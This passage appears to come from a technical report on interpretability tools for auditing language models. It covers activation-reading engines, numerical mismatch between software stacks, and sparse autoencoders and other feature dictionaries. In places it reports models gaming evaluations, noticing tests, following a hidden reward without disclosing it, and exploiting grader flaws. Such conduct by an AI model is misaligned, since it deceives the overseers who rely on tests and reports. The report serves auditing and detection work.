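An audit with a few hundred test conversations needs far less. But auditors may not be able to use a smaller model instead. Read and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed evaluations and that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being tested. They did not find these behaviors in smaller models.

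### Reading activations inside a serving engine

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built an open-source tool called vLLM-Lens. It is a plug-in for vLLM, an engine for running models, and it keeps vLLM's speed and ways of splitting work across GPUs. Version 1.1.0 is on the institute's GitHub account, UKGovernmentBEIS, as *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*.

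The auditor adds a setting to an ordinary request to get the residual stream at certain layers or to supply a steering vector. The plug-in intercepts the request and, if necessary, attaches PyTorch hooks on every GPU. It then has to track which activations belong to which request, because vLLM processes tokens from many requests together.

Suppose request A has a four-token prompt, request B is partway through its reply and adds one token, and request C has a three-token prompt. At any layer, the engine computes one matrix with eight rows. vLLM records where each request begins, here at rows 0, 4 and 5. If the auditor wants to steer only request C with a vector $v$, the plug-in changes

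$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + v \quad \text{for } i = 5, 6, 7,$$

and leaves the other rows alone. Reading works the same way, with the plug-in copying rows instead of changing them. When the layers are split by tensor parallelism, every GPU ends up with an identical copy of the residual stream. The plug-in therefore reads it from one GPU but has to steer on all of them.

It moves the copied activations to ordinary memory and compresses them without loss. When the reply is finished, it discards the activations for any extra tokens the engine computed and returns the rest with the text.

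vLLM-Lens lets an auditor question a model and probe it in the same run. Previously, researchers often generated replies with vLLM and then ran them again through Hugging Face's code to read the activations. vLLM-Lens also connects to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation framework, so a lie-detection probe can score each reply as part of an ordinary test.

vLLM-Lens's developers compared its speed with that of other tools on OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta. On one GPU, each tool generated 1,000 replies and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face with plain hooks, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's own version for vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM with no activations saved.

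The developers measured these ratios with one old model and one task, on the cluster for which they had tuned their tool. They tried to treat the Hugging Face-based libraries fairly by starting with batches of 512 prompts and halving the size until each run fitted in memory. The factor of 10.6 for nnsight is the ratio most likely to be out of date, because it was measured with version 0.6.3 and nnsight had reached version 0.8.4 by November. When the developers tried an unreleased version of nnsight's vLLM support, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four.

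A second benchmark tested size. The developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing examples, using machines with four H100 GPUs each.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs | Time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 2 | 1:58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 4 | 1:56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 16 | 3:22 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 745 | 20 | 5:43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 | 16 | 4:26 |

So an auditor with enough hardware can probe a trillion-parameter model in minutes, and can use a quantised release. The benchmark measured only time, so it doesn't show whether the probes detected lies accurately. It also doesn't include a comparison with nnsight at this scale, because nnsight's vLLM version ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several machines.

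vLLM-Lens is fast partly because it does less. At release, it could read and steer only the residual stream, so an auditor who wanted to study attention or individual experts had to add hooks or use another library. nnsight's vLLM version was more flexible, but it worked with only one release of vLLM and had no pipeline parallelism. Its developers had recently added tensor parallelism. TransformerLens has also moved towards larger models. In June TransformerLens was still working out how the bridge should load a model across several GPUs, and by September the maintainers had added this.

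Other groups have built similar tools. IBM's plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), lets the user list internal states in a configuration file, then records or changes them as the model generates text. Its examples include detecting prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack a model. In August, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, released its own fast engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes it as standardised and easy to use. Auditors now have several tools that work at the speed of a serving engine, but the tools are new and each has its own interface.

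### Borrowing someone else's hardware

Many auditors and most academic groups cannot afford sixteen H100s. They can instead use NDIF, the hosting service that Al Zami and colleagues used for their lie-detection experiments. NDIF keeps open-weight models loaded on shared GPUs and runs the nnsight experiments that researchers send it. Many users can share the same loaded copy, so they don't have to download or host the model themselves.

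Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF for scientists who study very large models but have no computing cluster of their own. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract from Northeastern University, also presents the service to neuroscientists as a way to record from and disrupt an artificial network in experiments that would be impossible on a brain. According to the abstract, the hosted models have many billions of parameters and run on remote high-performance computers. The service's tools include nnsight, nnterp and Workbench, a platform for exploring models and teaching.

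According to the abstract, a survey of 184 interpretability studies also found a 40% gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, between the models researchers usually analyse and the leading models. Much of the evidence that these techniques work therefore comes from models considerably weaker than those an auditor would most want to examine.

NDIF solves the hardware problem only for models it hosts. For any other model, the auditor has to ask NDIF to add it or find GPUs elsewhere. NDIF also receives the auditor's prompts and code, which is rarely a concern in published research but could be a problem in an audit if the test questions must stay secret.

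## Do the tools show the model as it is really run?

An auditor can load the right model and still read the wrong numbers from it, often with no error message. Simple mistakes about which text or vector the auditor is reading can do more damage than rounding differences between computers, which have attracted most of the recent research.

### Wrong tokens and wrong positions

The change in *transformers* 4.54 caused mistakes of this kind by making `output[0]` refer to only the first prompt in a batch. Suppose an auditor scores 100 replies with a probe `theta` and averages the scores with `(output[0] @ theta).mean()`. The result used to cover all 100 replies, but the same code now returns a single plausible number that covers only the first.

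Padding causes similar trouble. When the prompts in a batch have different lengths, the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds them on the right, `[:, -1]` selects the last real token of the longest prompt but a padding token for each shorter one. Activations at padded positions can also change between software releases. In a forum post, *GPT2Model model output inconsistency between different transformers versions*, a user reports that after an upgrade the same small GPT-2 model seemed to give new values only at masked positions, which the model is supposed to ignore. The new values changed the scores of a classifier that read the output.

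A chat model's input also needs special markers around each turn, which the developer's chat template adds. With the wrong template the model still answers, but the auditor is studying its response to input it wouldn't receive in ordinary use. According to TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, when a wrapped model generates poor text, the usual cause is token handling: the template, the padding side, or the marker that opens the text. These settings differ between models of the same architecture, so an auditor can't safely copy them from a related model.

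Saving a reply as text and tokenizing it again can also change its tokens. The model may have written a word in two pieces where the tokenizer would use one. *T1* (2026) describes an agent-training system that avoids this by keeping the tokens the model produced. An auditor can do the same by saving token IDs, the numbers that identify tokens, along with the text.

### Different activations, same predictions

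The parameter processing in TransformerLens's compatibility mode, which was the default before version 3.0, can change a probe's verdict. One step folds the learned scales of a normalisation layer into the next matrix. Suppose that for some token the normalised vector is $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$, the scales are $\gamma = (2, 0.5)$, and one row of the next matrix is $(3, 4)$. Without folding, the normalisation layer outputs $\gamma \odot \hat{x} = (2, -0.5)$, and the row gives

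$$3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-0.5) = 4.$$

With folding, the layer outputs $(1, -1)$ and the row becomes $(6, 2)$, which gives

$$6 \times 1 + 2 \times (-1) = 4.$$

Everything later in the model is the same, but an auditor who reads the output of the normalisation layer gets $(2, -0.5)$ without folding and $(1, -1)$ with it. A probe with direction $(1, 1)$ scores these readings 1.5 and 0. If the auditor set the threshold for "lying" at 1, the verdict would depend on whether folding was turned on in the library.

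Neither reading is wrong, but a probe is only reliable on the kind of activation it was trained on. Some methods need the processed version. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends it for the logit lens, a method that turns intermediate activations into predictions of the next token, and recommends raw parameters for comparisons with Hugging Face. Processing also subtracts a constant $c$ from all the logits at each position. The probabilities stay the same, because

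$$\frac{e^{z_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j - c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

so an auditor who compares logits could report a discrepancy that has no effect on behaviour.

The processing overwrites the parameters in memory, and undoing it requires reloading the model. An auditor who turns it on partway through a session will collect two sets of readings that don't match. Compatibility mode also brings back old hook names, and at least one of them reads a different point in the layer depending on the architecture. On most models `hook_attn_in` reads the residual stream before attention, but on OLMo 2, which normalises at a different point in the layer, it reads the stream after attention.

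### Rounding and batch size

Two computers can produce different activations from identical parameters and tokens if they add the same numbers in a different order. Many large models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) uses the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is too small to change the rounded total.

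A GPU adds up thousands of numbers to compute each entry of an activation, and the order in which it adds them can depend on how many requests it is processing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. In a large batch, each GPU core can add up a whole row by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a row between several cores and combine their partial sums, which changes the rounding. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user of a shared server can get different results for the same input because they don't control how many other requests are in the batch.

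An auditor's choice of what to measure can also change how the model is run. To read attention probabilities, nnterp has to run the model with a slower attention kernel (the GPU routine that computes attention), because the faster ones don't expose those values.

The effect on a single token is usually small. According to TransformerLens, the bridge and the original model normally differ by less than 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic and by less than 0.01 in BF16. But when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then continues from a different text.

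Yuan and colleagues measured this with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so chance should play no part. They ran four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, neither varied on that test. The two models that don't write out long reasoning varied much less.

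An auditor should therefore avoid regenerating a suspicious reply in order to study it. If the auditor feeds the saved tokens back into the model, rounding adds a small error $\varepsilon$ to each activation, and the probe's score becomes

$$\theta^\top (x + \varepsilon) = \theta^\top x + \theta^\top \varepsilon .$$

Only replies already close to the threshold are likely to cross it. If the auditor asks the question again, the model may write a different reply.

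### When rounding selects another expert

Small errors can grow in a mixture-of-experts model. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a half-precision test on Mixtral, one such model, in which the error in the logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. It attributes the unusually high variance to the router and recommends leaving the parameters unprocessed or running the model at higher precision.

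*Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, gives the example of a router that picks experts 2 and 7 for a token in one engine and experts 2 and 8 in another. Suppose the router's scores for experts 7 and 8 are 1.3021 and 1.3019. An error of 0.0003 is enough to reverse them. If $g$ is the weight that the router gives to the second expert, the layer's output changes by about

$$g\,\big(E_8(x) - E_7(x)\big),$$

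where $E_7(x)$ and $E_8(x)$ are the two experts' outputs. The size of this change depends on how different the experts are, so it can be large however small the rounding error was.

### Research software and serving engines

The best measurements of this mismatch come from reinforcement learning, where developers generate replies with a serving engine and then recompute each token's probability in separate training software. An auditor who takes replies from a deployed model and analyzes them with a research software library does much the same.

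*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares vLLM with training software that uses Hugging Face's model code. For Qwen3-1.7B, the log-probabilities from the two programs differed little on average, but in some batches they differed by nearly 1.0 for a token, so one program gave that token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In a reply from the larger Qwen3-8B, vLLM continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line.

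The gap was larger for a mixture-of-experts model. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 maths problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in the serving engine SGLang, then ran the same tokens through the training software Megatron. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a model without experts. When they recorded SGLang's choices and made Megatron use the same experts, the divergence fell to 0.00075. An auditor could use this method if the serving engine saves its routing choices.

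These figures cover output probabilities and choices of expert, so an auditor can't tell from them how far a probe's score would move. The gap also depends on the number format. *Relax* (2026) reports an average difference in log-probability between SGLang and Megatron on Qwen3-4B of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but keeps more digits.

Naming the format does not fully specify the arithmetic, though. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that a program that stores its results in BF16 may keep intermediate values in 32 bits, depending on how it combines operations. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) notes that serving engines also often compress the KV cache, which holds attention values for earlier tokens, to 8 bits. A research library that keeps these values at full precision would not reproduce this compression.

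*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* achieved exact agreement between training and inference software by using the same model code in both, with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared vLLM on four GPUs with training software that did not split the model. Batch-invariant kernels narrowed the gap only slightly, but giving both programs kernels that also allow for the number of GPUs closed it completely. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that such kernels can still give different results on different GPU designs.

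Serving engines now have modes that remove the effect of batch size on a model's output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes 50 trials with prompts cut from one long text. In normal mode, SGLang gave up to 18 different outputs for one prompt length, while in deterministic mode it gave only one for each length. vLLM's deterministic mode is off by default and still in beta, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, which lists the models its developers have tested. Of the five models on which vLLM-Lens ran its lie-detection probes, only GPT-OSS-120B is on that list, although unlisted models may also work.

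An auditor can avoid the mismatch between engines by reading activations inside the serving engine. vLLM-Lens does this, and vLLM itself can export activations as of version 0.18, as Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. The auditor still has to match the developer's settings and hardware.

### What the automatic checks miss

TransformerLens's verification suite compares TransformerBridge with the Hugging Face model. By default, according to its *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark* module, it runs on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic with one standard text. Rounding is then too small to hide errors in an adapter, but these settings are poorly suited to finding faults that appear only in long conversations or on a GPU in BF16. The suite also can't detect when an auditor uses the wrong chat template, because both versions of the model receive the same input.

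If the two versions differ slightly, the auditor can rerun both in 64-bit arithmetic. A difference caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of about a hundred million, while one caused by a bug will stay roughly the same size.

nnterp runs four tests when it loads a model, which Dumas lists. Each can miss a fault:

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Activations have the expected shape | The right shape from the wrong layer |
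| Attention probabilities sum to 1 | A later step that alters them before the model uses them |
| Changing an activation changes the output | A change at the wrong place, which also affects the output |
| Skipping a layer preserves the order of cause and effect | Wrong values in a computation that runs in the right order |

The tests don't compare the model's values with a reference, so they can't detect small numerical errors. nnterp also warns users if it hasn't been tested with their version of nnsight or *transformers*, and they can then run the full tests themselves.

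Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, is a weaker guide. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026) reports 68% coverage on 30 April 2026 for the code that all TransformerBridge adapters share, so about a third of the lines did not run in any test. Lines that do run can still be wrong, like the folding code that passed its test on the tiny copy of Trinity.

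### A fidelity record

An auditor can't remove every difference, but can record enough for someone else to find its cause:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact checkpoint, any add-ons, and the format of the parameters |
| Input | Token IDs, including template markers, system instructions and padding |
| Software | Versions of the tool, *transformers*, PyTorch and the serving engine |
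| Processing | Whether compatibility mode was on, and with which options |
| Reading point | Hook name, layer numbering, token positions, and whether the reading comes before or after normalisation |
| Arithmetic | Number format, KV-cache format and attention kernel |
| Hardware | GPU type and number, batch size, and any deterministic mode |
| Experts | Which experts the router chose for each token |

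The record should also include a direct comparison with the deployed model. The auditor could take a few dozen of its replies, with the token IDs and the serving engine's log-probabilities, and run the same tokens through the research tool. The record should give both the average and the largest difference in log-probability, because an average can hide a few tokens on which the two programs differ greatly. If the serving engine can export activations, the auditor can also compute each probe score from both sets and count how many verdicts change. For a closed model, the developer would have to supply the numbers from the serving engine.

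## What ready-made feature dictionaries and explanations can an auditor use?

Even when a tool reads a model's activations accurately, an auditor can rarely interpret the numbers one at a time, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the leading explanation, that models represent more features than their vectors have dimensions and so store them as overlapping directions. A probe tests only for a property chosen in advance, so to find out what else is in an activation, someone has to train a second network that translates it into features or words. Several teams have published such networks.

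### How a sparse autoencoder works

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard recipe for an SAE. An encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of feature values $f(x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

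$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0 ,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the SAE has three features with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero and every threshold is 5. For the activation $x = (3, 4.5)$, the encoder computes 3, 4.5 and $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4.5 = 5.4$. Only the third feature passes its threshold, so the reconstruction is $5.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32)$ and the squared error is 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is $0.09 + 0.5 = 0.59$. The first two features together would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the loss would be $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. Training therefore favours the one-feature reconstruction, despite its small error.

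An auditor who looks only at the features can't see anything in that error, and in real models the error isn't small. Shi and colleagues report that Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so as much as 35% could be unexplained.

### Transcoders and circuits

A transcoder has the same two parts but a different target. It reads the vector that enters an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. This makes it easy to calculate how one feature affects another in a later layer. If feature $i$ writes along direction $d_i$ and feature $j$ reads along direction $e_j$, then $i$ adds

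$$f_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the value of $j$ before its threshold. A feature with value 5.4 and an overlap of 0.5 adds 2.7. The overlap is the same for every prompt, and only $f_i$ changes.

Researchers use these contributions to draw an attribution graph, which traces the features that led to a particular output. The open-source circuit-tracer library builds such graphs from published transcoders. The graphs treat the model's attention as fixed, so they can't explain why it attended to one word and not another. They also include "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders miss. On an 18-layer model, Anthropic compared a separate transcoder for each layer with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. Shi and colleagues report that 37% of the paths through the graph, weighted by strength, avoided error nodes with the per-layer transcoders, compared with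 61% with the cross-layer transcoder.

### Where the labels come from

Features have no labels when training ends, and a dictionary can have a million features, which is too many to label by hand. The usual method is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source pipeline that writes the labels and scores them. A common score measures how well a language model can predict, from the label alone, where the feature is active.

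People easily find patterns in such passages. In an experiment on BERT, an early language model, they found one in 80% of the sets of top-activating sentences for the model's own coordinates and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. They confidently described one coordinate in three incompatible ways, depending on which of three text collections the sentences came from. An auditor should therefore check a label against the kind of text the audit covers before relying on it.

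Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active, not what it does. In May 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team gave a language model groups of three to five features with similar top passages and asked which one would steer a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.457 from the passages alone and 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features it connected to. Shi and colleagues, who summarise both experiments, report that the team considers the problem far from solved.

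### What an auditor can download

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) sorts the open-source tools by the step they perform. nnsight, nnterp and TransformerLens collect the activations, SAELens trains feature dictionaries on them, Delphi labels the features and SAEBench scores the results. The paper's own library, also called Interpreto, combines these steps in one package and uses nnsight to read the model.

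SAELens also loads dictionaries that other people have trained. According to the model page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the user names a release and then one SAE within it. An example of an SAE identifier is `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the TransformerLens hook name for the residual stream as it enters the ninth layer. As with a probe, the auditor has to read activations at exactly that point and with the same processing.

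Google DeepMind has published the largest collections. The first, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* still described it as the largest open set of such tools. Its licence lets anyone reuse it with attribution. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features for studying a particular behaviour. On a typical token, 30 to 60 of those features are active. It recommends the transcoders for studying circuits, and suggests the 16,000-feature versions because graphs from wider ones can take too much computation.

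Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two of Meta's models. Nguyen and colleagues trained their probe for evaluation awareness on the larger one.

| Release | Models | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | SAEs and transcoders for every layer; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest |
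| Goodfire's SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | SAEs |
| Anthropic's natural language autoencoders | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B | Text descriptions of activations at one layer of each model |

None of these releases covers a mixture-of-experts model such as GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5. An auditor can read those models' activations with vLLM-Lens, but would have to find or train a dictionary for them.

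An auditor can look at many of these features on Neuronpedia without installing anything. The site shows the passages that activate a feature. Its menu, as it appears in Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also lists steering, a circuit tracer, SAE evaluations, data exports and an API for scripts. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes a demonstration that focuses on safety-relevant features of the 27-billion-parameter chat model.

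### Tools that describe activations in words

Other tools describe activations in sentences instead of using a feature dictionary. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as part of its input and answer questions about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answer, usually because they wrote the instructions the model was following when it produced them.

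In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short text $z$. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. They train the pair to minimise

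$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction. Nothing in this formula requires readable text, and in some early runs the output became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team now trains both copies on ordinary summaries first. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the plain meaning.

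Editing an explanation can also change what the model does. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the reward appeared in the explanations. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

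Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced the release of the training code and of trained autoencoders for open-weight models. The release does not include the autoencoders for Claude. The released autoencoders are in kitft's *NLA Models* collection on Hugging Face. Neuronpedia runs two of them for free, for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request. At 1,920 tokens an hour, an auditor would need more than ten hours to read every token of 200 replies of 100 tokens each.

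The explanations often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's explanation named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but has no similar check for a statement about what the model was planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more often true. They treat the explanations as hypotheses to test with other methods.

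They are more wary of activation oracles. Rewording a question shifted their own oracles' scores by up to 10%, and the question can suggest an answer. When they asked one oracle why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names. But they trained these oracles with a minimal recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

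### One model and one layer

Someone has to train each of these instruments on the activations of a particular model, usually at a particular layer. The choice of layer can determine what an auditor finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers. Explanations of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned those flaws. Explanations of activations from two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the reason for them.

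Fine-tuning is a bigger worry for audits, because developers update their models often and many companies deploy a modified version of someone else's model. There is some evidence that dictionaries still work after fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for Gemma 3's chat models by continuing to train the base models' SAEs on the chat models' own replies. They cite earlier DeepMind results in which most features carried over and kept their accuracy and meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions of Claude, but say they did not study it carefully.

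An auditor can test this by running the old dictionary on the new checkpoint and measuring how much the reconstruction error has grown. A large increase shows that the dictionary no longer fits. A small increase is harder to interpret, because the error is averaged over many tokens and may barely change when a fine-tune adds one narrow behaviour. The dictionary could then fit well overall but have no feature for that behaviour. Something similar happened with the altered Claude Haiku 3.5. SAEs trained on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

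Another option is a crosscoder, a dictionary that researchers train on two checkpoints at once to find features that belong to only one of them. Anthropic's team found that the training formula itself produced some of these differences. When they calculated the sparsity penalty another way, the features exclusive to one model disappeared. Shi and colleagues note that a later version of the method isolated the difference the team expected.

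The cost of a new dictionary depends mostly on how many layers the auditor needs. Shi and colleagues collect the published figures:

| Task | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| All of Gemma Scope | Over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 |
| One SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 2B | Activations from 500 million tokens |
| Scoring one SAE on SAEBench | About 110 minutes on a consumer GPU, after 152 minutes of setup |

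Collecting 500 million tokens would take 58 days at 100 tokens a second, the slow rate in Goodfire's account of Kimi K2 Thinking, but about seven hours at 20,000 tokens a second, which a serving engine can reach. A well-equipped auditor could therefore make one dictionary for one layer, but not a full set for a large model. A natural language autoencoder takes more compute. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, and each activation then needs about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

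Outsiders have begun to build cheaper versions, with mixed results. anicka's *NLA Activation Verbalizer*, a small add-on, handles all 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 7B. The page for *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct NLA L18* warns that its fidelity is low and that its descriptions are probably "weak, sometimes-unfaithful hints".

### How good are the dictionaries?

SAEBench is the main public benchmark for SAEs. Its developers trained more than 200 of them on two small models, using seven designs, and scored each on eight measures. These include how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, how well a few features can detect a named concept, how well feature labels predict feature activity, and whether a user can remove one concept without disturbing others. The measures often give conflicting results. Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction and label scores for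 every design, but worsened a fault called absorption in all but one.

Absorption happens when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should be active. Suppose one feature stands for "begins with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active whenever "short" appears, which adds two units to the sparsity penalty. If the feature for "short" also includes the direction for "begins with S", it can reconstruct the activation alone, and the penalty falls to one unit. The general feature is then inactive on "short". Researchers found this in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, whose feature for words beginning with S otherwise worked fairly well. In the same way, a feature labelled "deception" could be inactive on the one kind of deception the auditor is investigating, so its inactivity would be poor evidence that the model is honest.

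The exception in SAEBench was the Matryoshka design, which trains the first part of the dictionary to work without the rest, so that general features must cover their cases without relying on specific ones. In tests on first letters, it cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page confirms that Gemma Scope 2 uses this kind of training.

Wider dictionaries can also split one concept into several features even when nothing in the data justifies the split. In a constructed example with only two true features, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly built features achieved a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary. An auditor who counts features, or watches only one of the several that represent a concept, could be misled.

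Some SAEBench measures are unreliable. Chanin (2026), whose audit Shi and colleagues describe, scored the same dictionary repeatedly and found that the results varied by 0.2% on some measures and by 23% on another. In a test on artificial data with known features, a dictionary made of the true features with exact values ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on a measure of how cleanly features separate concepts. Chanin recommends dropping that measure and a related one. He did not test the absorption measure.

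Korznikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic criticism. They fixed an SAE's encoder or decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained everything else normally. If high scores depended on learning the right directions, these SAEs should have done much worse than normal ones. They did about as well: 0.87 compared with 0.90 on label quality, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing facts.

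Shi and colleagues point out that these controls kept some trained parts, and that the gap widened when five features could work together instead of one. Other tests separate learned dictionaries from random ones more clearly. One used a task in which GPT-2 works out which person in a sentence receives an object, and tested whether changing a few features could change the answer as intended. An SAE with a random decoder did much worse than normal ones. In another test, on a model trained on chess games, SAEs recovered the position of the pieces with a score of 0.85, while SAEs trained on a copy of the model with random parameters scored 0.01. So the dictionaries do contain information that the model has learned, but a high score for label quality is weak evidence that the model uses a particular feature.

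Simple probes on the same chess model scored 0.98, and probes often outperform SAEs in other tests too. In a comparison on 500 concepts, probes and average-difference directions like Marks and Tegmark's detected the concepts better than SAE features. Another study tested SAEs under conditions that might have favoured them, such as scarce or mislabelled training data, but ordinary logistic regression still did better on average. Google DeepMind has since made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, although it hopes Gemma Scope 2 will be useful to others.

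For an auditor who already knows what to look for, a probe is therefore usually the better choice. The best argument for dictionaries is that they can help auditors find things nobody thought to test. These comparisons don't measure that, since they all begin with a named concept. Samuel Marks and colleagues came closer with an experiment in which they trained a classifier to identify people's professions from short biographies, using data in which gender always matched the profession. A person then read the labels of the 67 features that most influenced the classifier in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features changed nothing. However, the person knew the task, and nobody compared the result with a probe trained to find gender.

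## Would two auditors reach the same conclusion?

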